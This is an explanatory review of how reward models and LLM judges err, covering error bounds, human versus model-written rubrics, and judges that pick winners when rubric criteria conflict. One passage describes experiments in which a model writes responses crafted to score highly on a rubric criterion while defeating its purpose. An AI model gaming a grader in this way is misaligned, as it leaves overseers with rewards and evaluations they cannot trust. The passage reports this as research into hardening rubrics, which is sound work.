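### Two sources of error

Let c be the principle that ought to apply to a prompt, and ĉ the one that the reward model receives. Write Δ(c) for the true gap between two responses' scores under c, and D(c) for the gap that the reward model gives. The model is working from ĉ, so its total error is |Δ(c) − D(ĉ)|. Adding and subtracting D(c) gives

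Δ(c) − D(ĉ) = [Δ(c) − D(c)] + [D(c) − D(ĉ)]

|Δ(c) − D(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(ĉ)|

The second line follows because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The first term in that line is the error in judging under the right principle, and the second is the difference made by using the wrong one.

Take the two answers about the blue sky again. Suppose the right principle is "be brief", and the short answer's true lead under it is 1. The reward model would score that lead as 0.7, but the developer has supplied "explain fully", under which the model scores it as −2. The total error is 3, of which 0.3 comes from the model's judging and 2.7 from the wrong principle. A better judge wouldn't help, because the total error would still be 3 even if the model gave exactly 1 under "be brief".

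The two errors can also cancel, so the total error can be smaller than the bound. If the model gives 1.4 under "be brief" and 1.1 under the developer's "use at most 100 words", the two errors are 0.4 and 0.3, but the total error is 0.1.

Often no single principle is right, because users differ. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about the sky want a brief answer and 30% want a full one. The true gap, meaning the short answer's score minus the long answer's, is 1 for the first group and −2 for the second. Averaged over users, the short answer leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. If a developer assumes an even split, the average is −0.5 and the long answer wins. The second term in the general form of the bound multiplies the size of each gap by the error in that principle's share and adds the results, giving 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. This accounts for the entire error, because the reward model judges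 perfectly under both principles.

More detailed principles make judging easier but are harder to choose correctly. At the extreme, the principle "the preferred response is the second one" makes judging trivial, but the developer must already know the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between errors in choosing a principle and errors in judging by it. Consistent with this, their models judged more accurately from specific criteria than from scenarios, and more accurately from scenarios than from a general user profile. They also hypothesize that annotators might do better to describe the context than to rank responses, because a prompt probably has fewer relevant contexts than possible responses.

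The bound doesn't show which term is larger in practice. Researchers can measure the effect of the principle by changing only its wording and keeping the judge fixed.

### Stating priorities

Yu and colleagues did this with RewardAnything on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the correct response is concise and the incorrect one is longer and better formatted. They wrote eight principles, five that varied the priority of length and accuracy and three that varied in clarity. The last column of the table gives the verdict each principle seems to imply.

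| Principle, shortened | Better response on a hard pair |
|---|---|
| Only length matters | Incorrect one |
| Length first, correctness to break ties | Incorrect one |
| Length and correctness count equally | Unclear |
| Correctness first, length to break ties | Correct one |
| Only correctness matters | Correct one |
| "Good responses are preferred" | Left to the judge |
| "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" | Unclear |
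| Ranked rules, with correctness first | Correct one |

RewardAnything was right on 82.5% of pairs when the principle considered only correctness and on 81.6% when it put correctness first. These two principles imply the same verdict on every hard pair, so the small difference is probably noise. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle weighted length and correctness equally. Among the three principles that varied in clarity, the one with ranked rules worked best, and the one that only listed two objectives could be worse than the vague one.

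Yu and colleagues conclude that developers should rank their goals and explain how to apply them. The advice is sensible, but the test doesn't isolate clarity, because the principles also differ in what they ask for. "Accurate and detailed" gives a judge one reason to favour the correct response and another to favour the detailed one. The paper's discussion instead gives the example "accurate and concise", which would favour the correct response on both counts. The principle that weighs length and correctness equally also states that the worst responses are "short and concise", so some of the judge's errors may come from following that wording. One of the ranked rules is that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one, which nearly gives the judge the expected answer.

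A vague principle can also leave a judge open to manipulation. Roy and colleagues argue that the same judge with two different rubrics is in effect two different evaluators. In their example, a returns policy allows 30 days for electronics, but a fluent answer says 60. A judge whose rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" response may still give this answer a high score, even though the 60-day limit is made up.

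Roy and colleagues measured the problem with deliberate attacks. One language model writes a response that should score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model, which sees neither the attack strategy nor the score, checks whether the response defeats that purpose. These attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time. They then had a model revise the criteria, for example by listing things that should earn no credit or by capping the score when a certain fault is present. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement among judges hardly changed.

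### Rubrics written by people and by models

*RubricBench* compares human rubrics with ones the judge writes for itself. Its 1,147 pairs come from existing preference collections. The researchers kept pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the prompt had several requirements, the worse response looked better on the surface (for example, by being at least 1.5 times as long), or judges tended to reason badly about the pair.

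Two people independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Some items are only implied by the prompt, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. Each judge then chose between the responses with no rubric, with its own rubric and with the human one. The judge's instructions and settings otherwise stayed the same. The table shows accuracy in percent.

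| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |

The gap is about 27 points for most judges, and stronger models narrow it only slightly. In terms of the bound, these judges are fairly good at applying a rubric but poor at working out which rubric to apply.

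More computation didn't close the gap between self-generated and human rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. With human rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% using two items and 85.3% using eight. Even two human items gave it higher accuracy than a full rubric it generated itself.

One prompt asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and "to handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that handling every case is unrealistic and to state which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular programming tools and assumes that full coverage is possible. A judge using the model's rubric therefore rejects the honest response and accepts one that falsely claims to handle everything.

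In another prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate. The human standard is more debatable here, because some users would prefer an estimate at a clearly stated 3% to a question. People wrote both the human rubrics and the preference labels, so part of the 27 points may reflect shared human taste on matters the prompt leaves open. Departing from that taste is still an error if the developer wants the human standard, but it isn't necessarily bad reasoning.

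The size of the gap also depends on the choice of pairs. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had favoured pairs in which the worse response is superficially attractive. A judge would need less help from a rubric on ordinary pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on the safety prompts with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. These prompts make up only 7% of the benchmark but account for about a sixth of its overall gap.

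The researchers also compared the rubrics item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. The paper calls the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh, since an item can be reasonable even if it isn't in the human rubric.

### Generating better rubrics

In *RubricBench*, judges did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than with none. But *Beyond Rubrics* found that Qwen3-8B did worse with its own rubrics on RewardBench 2, and used a language model to sort a sample of the failures by cause. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% and misaligned or overly rigid ones for 24.1%. The rubric writer sees only the prompt, so it can't anticipate every difference between the responses.

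The paper's alternative is to write guidance once for a whole domain, such as safety or mathematics. A model is given 100 labelled cases, drafts several procedures for comparing responses, keeps those that work best on these cases, and adds principles to them. With this guidance, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.0% to 70.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.3% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The labelled cases probably explain much of the gain. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on safety prompts rose from 69.6% to 93.3%, and 100 examples of which answers are labelled better are a good way to learn the benchmark's policy on refusals, though a developer with a different policy would need different examples.

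Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to improve rubrics without any preference labels. Their system drafts five rubrics for a prompt and tests each criterion on five responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. A criterion's edge is

edge = share of strong responses that pass − share of weak responses that pass

The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge, adds useful criteria from the other drafts, and checks whether the rubric covers every request in the prompt. It then writes a deliberately bad response and one designed to satisfy the whole rubric, has a reviewer find faults in both, and turns those faults into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

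To test Rubricon, the researchers ranked responses from eight models by its generated rubric and by an expert's rubric. The rank correlation averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, a modest improvement on the 0.393 for RRD, the best earlier method, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones. On RubricBench's pairs, Rubricon agreed with the human preference 59.8% of the time and the next-best method 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Those figures exclude pairs whose scores were within 0.10 of each other, so they aren't directly comparable with the 85% for human rubrics.

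Using the edge also assumes that the stronger model's responses are better by the developer's standard. If GPT-5.1 tends to write long answers, two of its five responses might pass "be brief", compared with two of Llama's three. The edge would be 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, and the system would delete the criterion even if the developer wanted brevity.

Rubricon tests whether the text of a rubric affects the trained policy. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, changing only the rubrics. They then graded responses to 500 new prompts with physicians' rubrics. The policy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher than the one trained on RRD's, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

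### When the criteria conflict

Even a good rubric may not determine which response is better. In one *RubricBench* case, two answers about drinking water both satisfied every item of the human rubric. The judge chose the one that better fitted "healthy hydration practices", a criterion the rubric did not include. In another case, the prompt required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Neither response met the quarterback requirement, and the judge picked the one that met more items.

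Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with a benchmark called TradeoffBench. (A different group built RubricEval.) Their opening example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria but no weights.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
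|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A wins by 0.4 under the first weighting and loses by 0.4 under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't justify either verdict. A rubric determines a winner only if the same response wins under every weighting it permits. The bound from Pitis and colleagues assumes that the right principle determines a true gap between the responses, but this rubric only limits the gap to a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

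Human raters run into the same difficulty. In the MultiPref dataset, four people judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs where the criteria favoured different responses and all four raters agreed on which response each criterion favoured. In seven of these pairs, raters still chose opposite overall winners. In four of the seven, raters who had given identical ratings on every criterion disagreed about the winner.

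### Instructions to withhold judgement

Pan and colleagues tested whether judges recognise such conflicts by showing them only a list of which response each of five criteria favours, such as "same, A, same, B, same", without the question or the responses. Under the stated rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflict, the judge must answer "underdetermined". The instructions forbid weights, priorities and majority voting.

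Six open models judged 4,200 such lists without reasoning first. All six were right every time when one response was better or the two were equal. In the 1,345 conflicts, however, they still named a winner, from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Pan and colleagues call an unsupported choice of this kind "silent value completion", because the judge needs an extra value judgement to reach it. The term does not fit many of these verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two responses, GLM-4-9B chose whichever was labelled A in both orders on 766 pairs and chose the same response in both orders on only 176, so most of its 81% is position bias. Across the six models, 577 choices went to the same response in both orders. All of them favoured the response that won more criteria, although the instructions prohibit deciding by majority.

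Presentation also mattered, as it did when researchers reversed rating scales. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B without reasoning received the same information in three formats. It named a winner in 79% of conflicts with a list of labels, 28% with plus and minus signs, and 8% with a table.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models, including Qwen3-8B, judged every possible combination of five criteria in several formats with reasoning enabled. They broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts and made no mistakes on the other cases. A developer who wants a judge to withhold its verdict can simply ask it to, provided the judge reasons and already knows how each response did on each criterion.

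The judge makes errors again when it has to assess the criteria itself. Given the same rule and the actual text of the 23 MultiPref pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It followed the rule each time, but it found no conflict where four people had found one. These errors fall under the first term of the bound, the error in judging under the right principle.

### Premises that the judge leaves out

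Most rubrics include no rule for conflicts. Pan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicting pairs of responses to simple tasks such as comparing two numbers, showing each pair in both orders for a total of 400 judgements. With an explicit rule for conflicts, the model never named a winner. Without any instruction about trade-offs, it named one 176 times, although it could still answer "underdetermined".

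In 119 of the 400 conflicts (29.8%), GPT-6.1-sol named a winner without a stated reason for putting one criterion, or the number of criteria, ahead of the rest. These made up 68% of the verdicts that named a winner. The unstated premise was probably that the response that wins more criteria is better. The model named a winner in only 5% of conflicts where each response won one criterion, but in 66% of two-to-one conflicts and 96% of four-to-one conflicts. Whenever one response won more criteria and the model named a winner, it chose that response.

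The 29.8% figure may exaggerate how hard it is to get a model to state a premise. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of the 119 answers contained only the results for each criterion and the verdict. On MultiPref's more realistic responses, GPT-6.1-sol stated a premise for 29 of 36 such verdicts. A prompt that asked for the premise would probably get it more often. Even a stated premise might not be what produced the verdict, and the researchers don't claim to measure the model's internal reasoning.

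### Should a judge fill the gaps?

One could reply that filling gaps sensibly is what a judge is for. No developer can list every trade-off in advance, and a judge that returned "underdetermined" whenever two criteria conflicted would often be useless. Counting criteria is also a reasonable guess at what people want. HUMAINE is a collection in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues' results show how often the response that won more criteria was not the person's overall choice:

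| Criteria for and against the response | Comparisons | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three to one | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two to one, with one tie | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Even in the closest of these conflicts, counting criteria matched the person's choice about 87% of the time. This supports the reply, but it probably overstates how well the method works, because the same person supplied the criterion ratings and the overall verdict. A reward model's criterion ratings never come from the person whose verdict it is predicting. In MultiPref, when the researchers replaced a rater's own criterion ratings with the average of the other three raters' ratings, disagreement with that rater's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%.

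The case for having a model explain its verdict in writing is stronger when the verdict is used as a reward. A person reading one evaluation can notice an odd choice and overrule it, but in training, an assumption missing from the principle affects thousands of comparisons, and the policy learns it. The developer can't correct that assumption by editing the principle, because it was never in the text.

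Counting also makes the verdict depend on how the developer divides the rubric. In the travel example, each response wins two criteria. If the developer splits the length limit into "at most 12 words" and "one sentence", and B passes both, B wins three to two, even though nobody decided that brevity should matter more. Methods that split broad criteria or remove overlapping ones change the balance in the same way unless they also adjust the weights.

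Pan and colleagues accept filling gaps as long as the additions are recorded. In their proposed workflow, a language model scores each criterion, a program combines the scores under the stated rule, and any added premise goes into the record before the program runs again. The premise doesn't have to give exact weights. For HUMAINE, they required only that each of the four weights be between 0.2 and 0.4. A three-to-one majority then always wins, because the opposing criterion weighs at most 0.4 and the other three together weigh at least 0.6. A two-to-one majority might only tie, with 0.4 on each side, so the program withholds a verdict.

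The developer can also protect a particular value. When the researchers allowed safety a weight of up to 0.55, the program withheld its verdict on the 238 three-to-one conflicts in which safety alone opposed the other criteria, and it still decided the other 518. Someone reading the rule can see why the program withheld those verdicts and can disagree with the 0.55 limit.

Withholding a verdict is harder in reinforcement learning, because GRPO uses any difference between scores, whether or not the principle supports it. The developer therefore has to specify in advance how to balance the principle's requirements, either with weights in a formula or with an order of priority in the text, and still has to add a veto for any requirement that nothing should outweigh. Yu and colleagues wrote an order of priority into their principle for refusals.
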